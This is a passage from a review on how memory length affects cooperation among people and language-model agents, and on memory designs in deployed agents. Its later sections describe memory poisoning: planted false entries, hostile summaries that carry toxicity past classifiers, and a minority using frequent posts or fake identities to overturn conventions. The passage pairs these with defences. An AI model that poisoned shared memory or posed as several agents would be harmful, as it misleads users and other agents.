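Cooperation started near 50% in every condition and soon dipped. It kept falling to about 10% without a record, but recovered to more than 50% with a record of any length. Over the last 70 rounds, it was highest at M = 2, at about 60%, significantly higher than at M = 0 and M = 4. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that some memory is better than none, but weaker evidence that two rounds is the best length, since one or three might be just as effective.

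Most students (70% to 80%) were conditional cooperators, who generally cooperated if the partner had done so in at least half of the rounds shown. A longer record affected them in two opposite ways. Students who saw nothing but cooperation were less likely to defect when the record was longer. But past defections discouraged them more than past cooperation encouraged them, and a longer record could hold more of both. Ma and colleagues model the probability that one conditional cooperator cooperates with another as

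$$\left(\frac{n}{M}\right)^{\alpha M}\left(1-\sigma^{M}\right),$$

where n is the number of recorded rounds in which the partner cooperated, and the fitted values are α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30. After a perfect record, such a player still defects 30% of the time at M = 1, 9% at M = 2 and 1% at M = 4. If the partner cooperated in only half of the recorded rounds, the first factor is 0.87 at M = 2 and 0.76 at M = 4. Most of the gain from a longer clean record has arrived by M = 2, while the cost of a mixed record keeps growing.

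The model reproduces the peak at M = 2, but this is a weak test because the model has two adjustable parameters and only a few average cooperation rates to match. The students' choices support it more directly, since those who saw only defection were significantly more likely to try cooperating again at M = 1 than with longer records. This difference matters because most pairs ended up either always cooperating or always defecting, and rarely left either state.

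### Seven language models in four games

The students saw at most four past rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues let language-model agents see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that they would keep the same partners, that there was a 99% chance of another round, and that they should maximise their long-run payoff. Agents wrote out their reasoning before each choice.

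They played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were those of the students' game multiplied by 100.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep one point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
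- **Trust game.** Two players earn 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but one of them can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperative partner.

The table shows cooperation rates, in per cent, for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
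| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

In 15 of the 18 combinations where longer history reduced cooperation, the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points between M = 2 and M = 80. The three smaller declines all involved Mistral-7B.

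Liu and colleagues report that cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten combinations, but this holds only for M = 2 and above, and even there Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 90% in the trust game at M = 10. No model resisted the effect of long memory in every game. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly in three games, but its cooperation collapsed in the trust game, so resistance to long memory isn't a fixed property of a model.

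In the traveler's dilemma, the drop in the cooperation rate can overstate how much agents lose from longer memory. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 89% at M = 2 to 8% at M = 80, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, because the agents mostly settled on claiming 4 instead of 5. The loss was much more serious for GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where the average payoff fell from 189 to 114, close to the 100 that agents get from mutual defection.

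Some averages also combine very different runs. In the traveler's dilemma at M = 40, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one fully cooperative run and two runs where cooperation failed would produce. With only three runs per setting, a few early choices can change the average a lot.

### Is it the length of the record or its content?

Liu and colleagues think that occasional defections start the decline. One defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the prompt for many rounds and gives each agent more reason to distrust the other. A case study in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) illustrates the process. One of two agents that couldn't communicate defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two then retaliated and forgave at different times, much like tit-for-tat players after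 a mistake. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the game ended in round 30. In another game, agents that could exchange messages returned to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection. These are single games, so they don't show how often cooperation collapses.

Alternatively, the models might handle long prompts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game record at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates, in per cent, with those for genuine records.

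| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |

Length alone can't explain the collapse, because cooperation recovered without a shorter record. But replacing the older rounds both removed real defections and added invented cooperation. All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with two real rounds alone, so the invented history must itself have encouraged cooperation. Filling the older rounds with neutral text would show how much of the recovery comes from removing defections.

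A variant in the traveler's dilemma comes closer to separating the two. Its invented rounds kept the original mix of higher and lower claims but pushed each claim to the nearest extreme. With two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time when every invented round was cooperative, but only 3% with this mixed record. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 52% to 29%, while Gemma-3-12B's barely changed. Recorded defections therefore greatly reduce cooperation in some models but not in all.

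These agents played only against copies of themselves. Giving an agent a falsely clean record could be dangerous if its partner intends to defect.

### Mixed groups of short- and long-memory agents

Liu and colleagues also paired an M = 2 agent with an M = 80 agent in the trust game. In all five models tested, the long-memory agent cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both agents played the same game, so the gap can't come from different experiences. But it might come partly from their roles, because the two players face different incentives and the published results include the long-memory agent only as the second player.

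The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players face the same payoffs. The figures are group cooperation rates in per cent.

| Model | Three short | Two short, one long | One short, two long | Three long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
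| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that distrust spreads from long-memory agents to the rest of the group. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit this conclusion, but those for Llama-4-Scout-17B contradict it, because its mixed groups cooperated more than groups in which every agent had a short memory.

An agent that cooperates more than its partners also earns less than they do. In the GPT-OSS-20B groups with two long-memory agents, the short-memory agent contributed 37.7% of the time and the long-memory agents 5.0%. At those rates, the short-memory agent earns an average of 0.86 points per round and the others earn 1.19. Everyone would earn 1 if nobody contributed. Short recall, which Liu and colleagues describe as a form of forgiveness, also made the agent easy to exploit in these groups.

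### The role of written reasoning

When agents gave their choice without written reasoning, longer memory usually did less harm. Averaged over all 28 combinations, the published rates fell from 77% at M = 2 to 50% at M = 80 with reasoning, and from 75% to 60% without it, so removing the reasoning cut the average decline by almost half.

The effect of reasoning varied greatly between models and games. In the trust game at M = 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91% to 2% even without reasoning, so cooperation can decline without the model writing out an argument.

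Without reasoning, some models may repeat one choice and ignore the record. Gemma-3-12B contributed 0% of the time in the public goods game at every memory window except M = 3, where it contributed 79%. The results for several other models without reasoning also jump at M = 3, to roughly the level they reach with reasoning, which may indicate a problem with those runs.

Liu and colleagues then looked at what the agents wrote. Defensive words such as "risk" and "betray" were about as common at M = 80 as at M = 2, but cooperative words became rarer, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. Word counts can't establish the cause, because agents have less cooperation to write about once it has failed.

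To test the cause directly, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game that emphasised future consequences. At M = 80, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in games the model had not trained on, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma result was less reliable, because cooperation still collapsed in some runs at other window lengths.

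The researchers selected the training examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choices, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate from the choices alone, without any effect from the forward-looking style. It didn't just memorise an answer label, because the label for contributing in the public goods game is also the label for the lowest, least cooperative claim in the traveler's dilemma. But a general habit of cooperating would also transfer between games. Training a second model on cooperative examples without the forward-looking style would help to show whether the style matters.

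Playing the fine-tuned model against a persistent defector would show whether others could exploit it.

### Agents that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, simulated 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, which moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with every agent nearby. Each agent received its neighbours' positions and current choices, and a separate record of its last M encounters with each of them. Agents gained 1 point for mutual cooperation and lost 1 for mutual defection, so an agent surrounded by defectors was better off alone.

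In the main experiment, each agent had random scores for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism. In a second version, the prompt didn't mention personality.

| Window M | Cooperation rate, with personalities | Average neighbours | Cooperation rate, without personalities | Average neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | 0.962 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.8 | 0.834 | 7.1 |
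| 2 | 0.139 | 2.7 | 0.750 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.5 | 0.509 | 7.1 |

Agents with personalities and no record formed large, stable clusters of cooperators. At M = 1, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and at M = 3 the population scattered into isolated defectors. Without personalities, cooperation declined much less, falling to about half at M = 3.

Hishiki and colleagues suggest that disagreeable or neurotic agents defect first and that long memory then spreads distrust. Agreeable agents did cooperate more, with a correlation of 0.55 at M = 1. But the version without personalities removed both the differences between agents and the text that could lead them to act out their traits. Giving every agent the same average personality scores would show which matters. The version without personalities also had only three runs per window, compared with ten in the main experiment.

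The wording of a prompt can have effects this large. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 agents the same strategic persona in different formats and had them play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation between two such agents was 98% with a plain format and 23% with a descriptive one. Changing how the prompt presented past rounds shifted cooperation by no more than 14 percentage points in any of the four models tested.

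Random errors may have added to the distrust in the moving population. The simulation reversed 3% of choices at random. An agent with 17 neighbours who all intend to cooperate has a 40% chance of seeing at least one defection if it sees only their current choices, and an 87% chance if it also sees three past choices from each. Longer memory can therefore make a cooperative neighbourhood look less trustworthy.

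Hishiki and colleagues also measured the tone of the sentences in which agents discussed the past, on a scale from −1 to 1. It fell from 0.60 at M = 0 to −0.24 at M = 3. It also fell within the first 30 steps, from 0.49 to −0.09, which they take as evidence that the model is inclined to interpret longer records negatively. But about half of the agents began as defectors, so longer records also contained more real defections early on, and the negative tone may have been accurate.

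### Why did zero memory help in one study and hurt in the others?

Zero memory (M = 0) meant different things in these studies. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, a player with M = 0 knew nothing about its partner's behaviour. In the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, a player with M = 0 could see what every neighbour was currently doing, which is closer to M = 1 in the other two studies. At M = 1, all seven models tested by Liu and colleagues cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

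*NetworkGames* (2025) supports this explanation. Its language-model agents also had personalities and played on a network. Removing the history between two agents left cooperation almost unchanged, at about 49%, but hiding information about neighbours' behaviour cut it from about 45% to 25%.

Movement probably helped as well. An agent can walk away from a defector without keeping a record, and cooperators who stay together earn more. In the study by Liu and colleagues, partners were fixed, so agents couldn't leave. The prompt stressed that choices would influence future rounds, but agents with M = 0 couldn't see whether anyone had responded to their behaviour, and they often reasoned as if they were playing a single round.

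These differences don't explain why a few remembered encounters reduced cooperation so much more in the moving population. In the prisoner's dilemma, six of the seven models in Liu and colleagues' study still cooperated at least 85% of the time with M = 80. Personalities, random errors and the ability to leave could all contribute. Repeating the simulation with agents fixed in place, or with neighbours' current choices hidden, would help separate their effects.

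### Newer models and cases where longer memory helped

No published study appears to have varied memory length in social dilemmas with the leading models of 2026, but related experiments suggest that the question still matters for recent models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models, including versions of Gemini 3, consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when partners kept changing.

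Recent models also respond strongly to how a partner behaves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time on average with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one. A longer record could therefore change their choices, but these experiments don't show in which direction.

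*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of *The Memory Curse* and shares several of its researchers. They compared M = 2 with M = 40 in seven families of small open-weight models. From each family they took the base model, trained mainly to predict text, and two later versions trained to follow instructions or to produce preferred answers. Across six games with two choices each, longer memory lowered cooperation by an average of about 8 percentage points in the first later version and 11 in the second. In the base models the average fall was only about 1 point, although cooperation rose in five of the seven families.

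Later training therefore seems to make models more vulnerable to long memory, though the base models may only have responded less to the game. In a version of the donation game with M = 40, they donated about 54% of the time whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 or only 1.1 times the cost. An agent that barely responds to payoffs may not respond much to its partner's history either, so its stable cooperation isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

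An older result shows that more cooperation isn't always an improvement. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 began defecting after five to ten rounds. With a memory window of M = 10 it continued to defect, but with M = 100 it returned to full cooperation after round 50. The researchers regarded continued defection as the expected outcome and attributed the renewed cooperation to a cooperative bias. Window length made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

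Longer memory more clearly helped the fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. In the trust game, its cooperation with copies of itself rose from 92% at M = 2 to 100% at M = 80, while the original model's fell from 38% to 35%. The fine-tuned agents mostly remembered cooperation, so a longer record gave them more evidence that their partners would cooperate.

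## Persistent memory in deployed agents

The agents in the models and experiments discussed so far had a record of known length and usually saw all of it. Deployed agents combine several kinds of memory, and much of what they store never reaches the model when it makes a decision.

### How deployed agents remember

An agent's recent context is the text of its current session, including the user's messages, its own replies and its tools' output. In the agents that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the agent loses anything it hasn't saved elsewhere when the session ends. A session can also exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes compaction, which summarises older conversation as a session approaches that limit.

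Written summaries carry information between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for itself about each project, such as build commands and the user's preferences. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes at the start of every session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

A searchable store keeps many separate facts, and the agent looks some of them up when needed. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes a service in which a language model extracts facts from conversations and merges them with those already stored. The agent can then retrieve every fact about a user or only those most similar to the current conversation.

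ChatGPT keeps a profile of each user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the profile's possible sources. A background process reads across conversations and rewrites the profile. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents this process partly as a remedy for the problem that saved memories "tend to go stale over time".

Agents can also share a store. Anthropic's memory stores are collections of text documents that developers can attach to many sessions. A session can write to an attached store by default, but developers can make the store read-only.

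| Memory | What it keeps | What the agent consults | How entries expire | Who can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent context | The current session | All of it | The session ends, or a summary replaces older text | The user, the agent and its tools |
| Claude Code's notes | Lessons about one project | The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes | Someone edits or deletes them | The agent |
| Memory Bank | Facts extracted from conversations | All facts about one user, or the closest matches | After a time the developer sets, or when new information invalidates them | Agents and developers with permission |
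| ChatGPT's profile | A summary, saved memories and links to other sources | Whatever seems relevant | ChatGPT updates them or the user deletes them | ChatGPT and the user |
| Shared store | Up to 10,000 documents | The documents the agent opens | Someone deletes them | Developers and any session with write access |

An agent's memory store corresponds to the record in adaptive play, the text that reaches the prompt to the sample, and expiry to forgetting. In a short session, the agent sees its whole record, so the sample size s equals the record length M. A searchable store has a large M and a small s. A shared store resembles the single record that every player samples in Young's model.

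Expiry dates limit how old an agent's memory entries can be, but not how many it keeps. With a 30-day limit, an agent that has ten interactions a day keeps about 300, while an agent with one a week keeps about four. The same setting can therefore give one agent a long memory window and another a very short one.

Claude Code loads the top of its notes file rather than the newest entries, so the notes don't work like a memory window. If it added each new note at the end of a long file, it would keep seeing the oldest notes and miss the latest.

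### Where the comparison with a memory window fails

Players in adaptive play draw a random sample, but a searchable store returns whatever best matches the current task. Suppose a store holds 90 notes recommending A and ten recommending B. A random sample of five has less than a 1% chance of containing a majority for B. But if the B notes match the task most closely, all five results could recommend B. So even a store with a long record can give the agent a very unrepresentative sample.

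A summary can also remain in memory after the observations it was based on are gone. With M = 20, an old convention disappears from the record after 20 new observations. But if the agent has summarized its experience as "this team uses A", the summary doesn't show whether it was based on two observations or 200. The model might rewrite it after a single contrary observation or keep it after a hundred.

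In deployed systems, a memory can remain after its source or history is gone. Past versions of a memory in Memory Bank expire after 365 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, so a merged fact can outlast its history. Developers can label each version with its source, but they don't have to. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

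Rewriting can also improve a memory. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to one that the user went there in July 2026. A fixed window can only keep or drop the original note.

Repeated rewriting can gradually change what a memory means. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and proposes measuring it as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory and of a trusted original record. The paper offers a framework but does not measure the rate of drift. To illustrate, if each rewrite had a 2% chance of dropping the qualification "only for small projects", there would be a 64% chance of it being missing after 50 rewrites.

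Shared memory stores also violate the assumption that agents' errors are independent. A false observation in an agent's own record can directly mislead only that agent, but every agent may read a false entry in a shared store, so their errors no longer cancel out across the group.

### Outdated memories

*STALE* is a set of 400 scenarios that tests whether assistants notice when an old memory no longer holds. In one, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions that they have broken a leg. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked assistants whether the old fact still held, made requests that wrongly assumed it did, and asked for practical help that depended on the change.

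The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of questions correctly overall. When new information concerned the same fact as an old memory, the model recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. It answered correctly only 30% of the time when the question assumed that nothing had changed. Users' requests often assume things that are no longer true, so tests that ask an agent directly whether a memory is current can overstate how well it will behave.

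Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system for storing and retrieving memories. In 60.5% of cases, the three entries LightMem recalled when new evidence arrived included the corresponding old one. But it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so old and new memories stayed side by side. The researchers' own prototype decided whether to retire old memories as soon as new evidence arrived. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it gave suitable practical help in fewer than half of the scenarios.

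Outdated information in memory may mislead a model even when the model is told that newer information replaces it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the latest fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

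Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the average number of retrieved statements rose from about four to 34, although the correct fact was always among them. In the majority model, a larger sample protects an agent from errors, but a correction works differently because one new statement should override any number of old ones.

The outdated facts in this test often matched real-world knowledge, while the corrections were invented. One correction named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Some errors may therefore reflect what the models learned in training rather than a preference for older memories. But in other tests, agents that carry out tasks with software tools also failed to use some memories. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the correct latest value in 55 difficult test episodes but acted on it in only 30.

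OpenAI reports progress on a related problem, with ChatGPT's long-term accuracy rising from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026 (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the results from *STALE*.

### Do agents check where a memory came from?

If each memory links to its source, an agent can check whether the memory is still valid. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents use such links. Each agent inherited six one-line memories and could inspect the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory prohibited a tempting action, such as repeating a discount that had lost customers. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, but the agent could learn this only by checking that memory's source.

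In the main run with six models, agents checked that source 20% of the time, whereas they would have checked it a third of the time if they had chosen two memories at random. As a result, 77% of decisions followed the outdated prohibition. The agents followed the newer record in all 32 cases where they saw it.

Nakayashiki then used one of the agent's two checks on the outdated memory. Decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, without any extra checks. Ten more models showed the same pattern, improving by an average of 62 percentage points. But Nakayashiki already knew which memory was outdated, and a deployed agent would not.

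Telling agents to prefer checking memories that limited an action they were considering also helped, without revealing the answer. In one test, it raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points. The instruction suited a scenario in which the outdated memory was a prohibition, and it might not help with an outdated recommendation. Showing the date of the latest source record had little effect. With four checks instead of two, agents reached the critical source 89% of the time.

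The prohibition became locked in without a long record of observations. It survived as a single sentence because agents treated it as settled and used their checks elsewhere. Recording where memories come from can weaken this kind of lock-in only if agents have enough checks and use them on the right memories.

*PACMI* (2026) proposes moving some of this work from the agent to the memory system. The system records which memories depend on which evidence, so that when a new observation invalidates one memory, it can also re-evaluate the others that depend on it. It keeps the old versions so that it can answer questions about the past.

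### Behavioural drift and conformity

A true memory can also influence decisions it doesn't apply to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's general preferences, such as being impatient or careful with money. They measured whether the agents chose worse settings for software tools in professional tasks where those preferences were irrelevant.

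All eight models drifted, and their settings were worse in 38% to 83% of cases with these memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The effect remained in three widely used memory systems, and neither prompt warnings nor relevance filters fully removed it. The researchers repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios to expose the problem, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

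If many agents served users with similar preferences, the agents could all drift in the same direction. An arbitrary practice could then spread without any agent copying another. But Dabas and colleagues tested individual agents, so this remains an inference.

There is less evidence on how memory affects conformity, the tendency to adopt a view because others hold it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite earlier work in which language-model agents changed their opinions under peer pressure, at thresholds that differed between models. No published study appears to have measured whether persistent memory raises or lowers those thresholds. A stored record of what most agents once believed might sustain the pressure to conform after many of them had changed their minds.

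### False and hostile entries

Models sometimes store things in memory that nobody told them, and someone may plant false information there. Google Cloud warns that an agent may act on such entries in later sessions. It recommends screening prompts, testing agents with simulated attacks and isolating agents that can affect other systems.

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) measured how false entries affect agents' answers by making half of the stored entries false. The answers scored only 0.23 to 0.47 on three tests, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. Filtering entries by relevance, novelty or age can't solve this problem, because a false graduation date is just as relevant and recent as the true one. The proposed defence checks whether the original conversation supports an entry before storing it.

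A hostile agent can affect other agents through a summary that looks harmless. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions. In each pair, the first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. Later agents saw the message they were answering and a running summary of the rest of the discussion.

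A classifier scored the toxicity of every text from 0 to 1. All the summaries scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for flagging a text. Even so, later replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

| Filter | Remaining gap in toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.140 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.086 |
| Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.103 |
| Redact toxic messages before storing them | 0.0004 |
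| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.0006 |

Cleaning messages before they entered the conversation or the summary almost eliminated the gap. Wang and colleagues argue that a finished summary can preserve a conversation's hostile framing without the insults that a classifier would detect. Keeping toxic messages out of the summary wasn't enough either, perhaps because later agents could still see the message they were answering.

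The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. These results are for GPT-4o-mini, and with Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.015 without any filter. The experiment also looked at hostile tone rather than false facts. False facts may spread differently, and a toxicity filter would miss them.

### When some agents post more than others

The thresholds for a committed minority assume that every agent is equally visible, but in a shared store or message board, an agent can increase its influence by posting more often. The following example is our own calculation.

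Suppose that 5% of agents always promote B and post five times as often as everyone else. For every 100 agents, the five committed ones write 25 posts while the other 95 write 95, so the committed agents supply

$$\frac{5\times5}{5\times5+95}=\frac{25}{120}=20.8\%$$

of what others observe. In the majority model, this exceeds the 16.5% threshold for M = 5, so a minority of one in 20 could overturn the convention.

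Longer windows make this harder but don't prevent it. To reach the threshold, the same minority would need to post about 3.8 times as often as others at M = 5, about six times at M = 12 and about 12 times at M = 100. Automated agents can easily differ that much in how often they post.

Counting each source once returns the minority's share to 5%, well below the threshold. To do this, the system has to choose sources at random and then read one post from each. Removing duplicate sources from the last five posts would not work, because in a large population those posts nearly always come from five different agents, and frequent posters are still more likely to be among them.

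Agents can get around this limit by using false identities. If each committed agent controls five accounts that post at the normal rate, those accounts make up 25 of every 120 apparent sources, or 20.8% again. A source limit is therefore only as reliable as the system's ability to tell whether two accounts belong to the same agent. Even when nobody is cheating, the limit has the drawback of giving an agent that has completed 100 tasks no more weight than an agent that has completed one.

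### How the designs compare

The table compares memory designs for populations that follow conventions. "Capture" means a committed minority overturns the convention. "Tested" refers to experiments with language-model agents, and "inferred" to conclusions from theory or from simulations with simpler agents.

| Design | Speed of agreement | Lock-in | Resistance to capture | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
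| Short window | Fast in well-mixed groups | Weak | Low | Speed tested; capture tested at M = 3 and M = 5 without varying memory; lock-in inferred |
| Long window | Slower in well-mixed groups | Strong | Higher | Speed tested only up to M = 10; the rest inferred |
| Small sample from a long store | Slow to reflect new behaviour | Stronger with a longer store | Depends mainly on sample size, but capture takes longer | Inferred |
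| Expiry dates | Faster adjustment after a change | Weaker | Low if few recent entries remain | Inferred |
| Source limits | Probably little effect | Probably little effect | Stops frequent posting but not false identities | Inferred |
| Recorded origin | Checks take extra time | Weaker if agents check | May help if agents check | Tested for outdated memories; capture inferred |
| Separate stores | Fast within groups, slow between them | Local conventions can persist | Limits spread, but small groups are vulnerable | Inferred, partly from tests on networks |
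| Human-approved fixed rules | Immediate if agents comply | Strong until someone changes the rule | High if only trusted people can edit | Inferred |

These ratings don't apply to cooperation. Longer records often harmed it, and Liu and colleagues found that a record's contents mattered as well as its length. A design that works well for agreeing on a file format may therefore be a poor choice for agents that negotiate or share resources.

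A long memory store protects a convention less than its size suggests if agents consult only a small part of it. In the majority model, the critical mass is 16.5% both for agents that draw five random observations from a store of 100 and for agents that store only five. This is because, once behaviour settles, an observation is equally likely to show B whichever store it comes from. The longer store only delays a takeover, because old observations take longer to leave it. Retrieving observations by relevance instead of at random could raise or lower the critical mass.

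The effect of an expiry date depends on whether it is counted from when a note was written or when it was last read. Anthropic recommends that developers using its memory tool periodically delete files that agents haven't accessed for a long time. This saves space, but a false or outdated note that agents read every day would never expire. An age limit would eventually remove it, along with sound rules that agents still need. Deleting a note also won't help if an agent has already copied its conclusion into a summary.

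Separate stores keep a false entry from reaching everyone, but they also let fewer committed agents change a group's norms. If 1,000 agents use 50 stores, 20 to a store, four committed agents who share a store are 0.4% of the population but 20% of that store's users, which is above the threshold for M = 5. Groups that rarely interact may also settle on different conventions, as agents did in clustered networks. Developers could combine the two approaches by giving all agents a read-only store of common rules and each group its own store for everything else. Anthropic's documentation supports this arrangement.

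When humans approve the rules, agents don't need to agree on them among themselves. Users of Claude Code can write such rules in files that the tool loads at the start of each session, and organisations can install a central file that individual users can't exclude. But the model treats these files as context, so it may not follow them, and it may pick arbitrarily between conflicting rules. Anthropic advises developers to use permission settings or automatic checks when they need to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

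Fixed rules also make people responsible for noticing when a convention is out of date. Agents without write access can't replace a bad rule, however much evidence they gather against it, and Nakayashiki's agents rarely checked a prohibition that looked settled. Giving each rule a review date would prompt someone to reconsider it without letting it lapse automatically. No published experiment appears to have compared scheduled reviews with automatic expiry in a population of agents.
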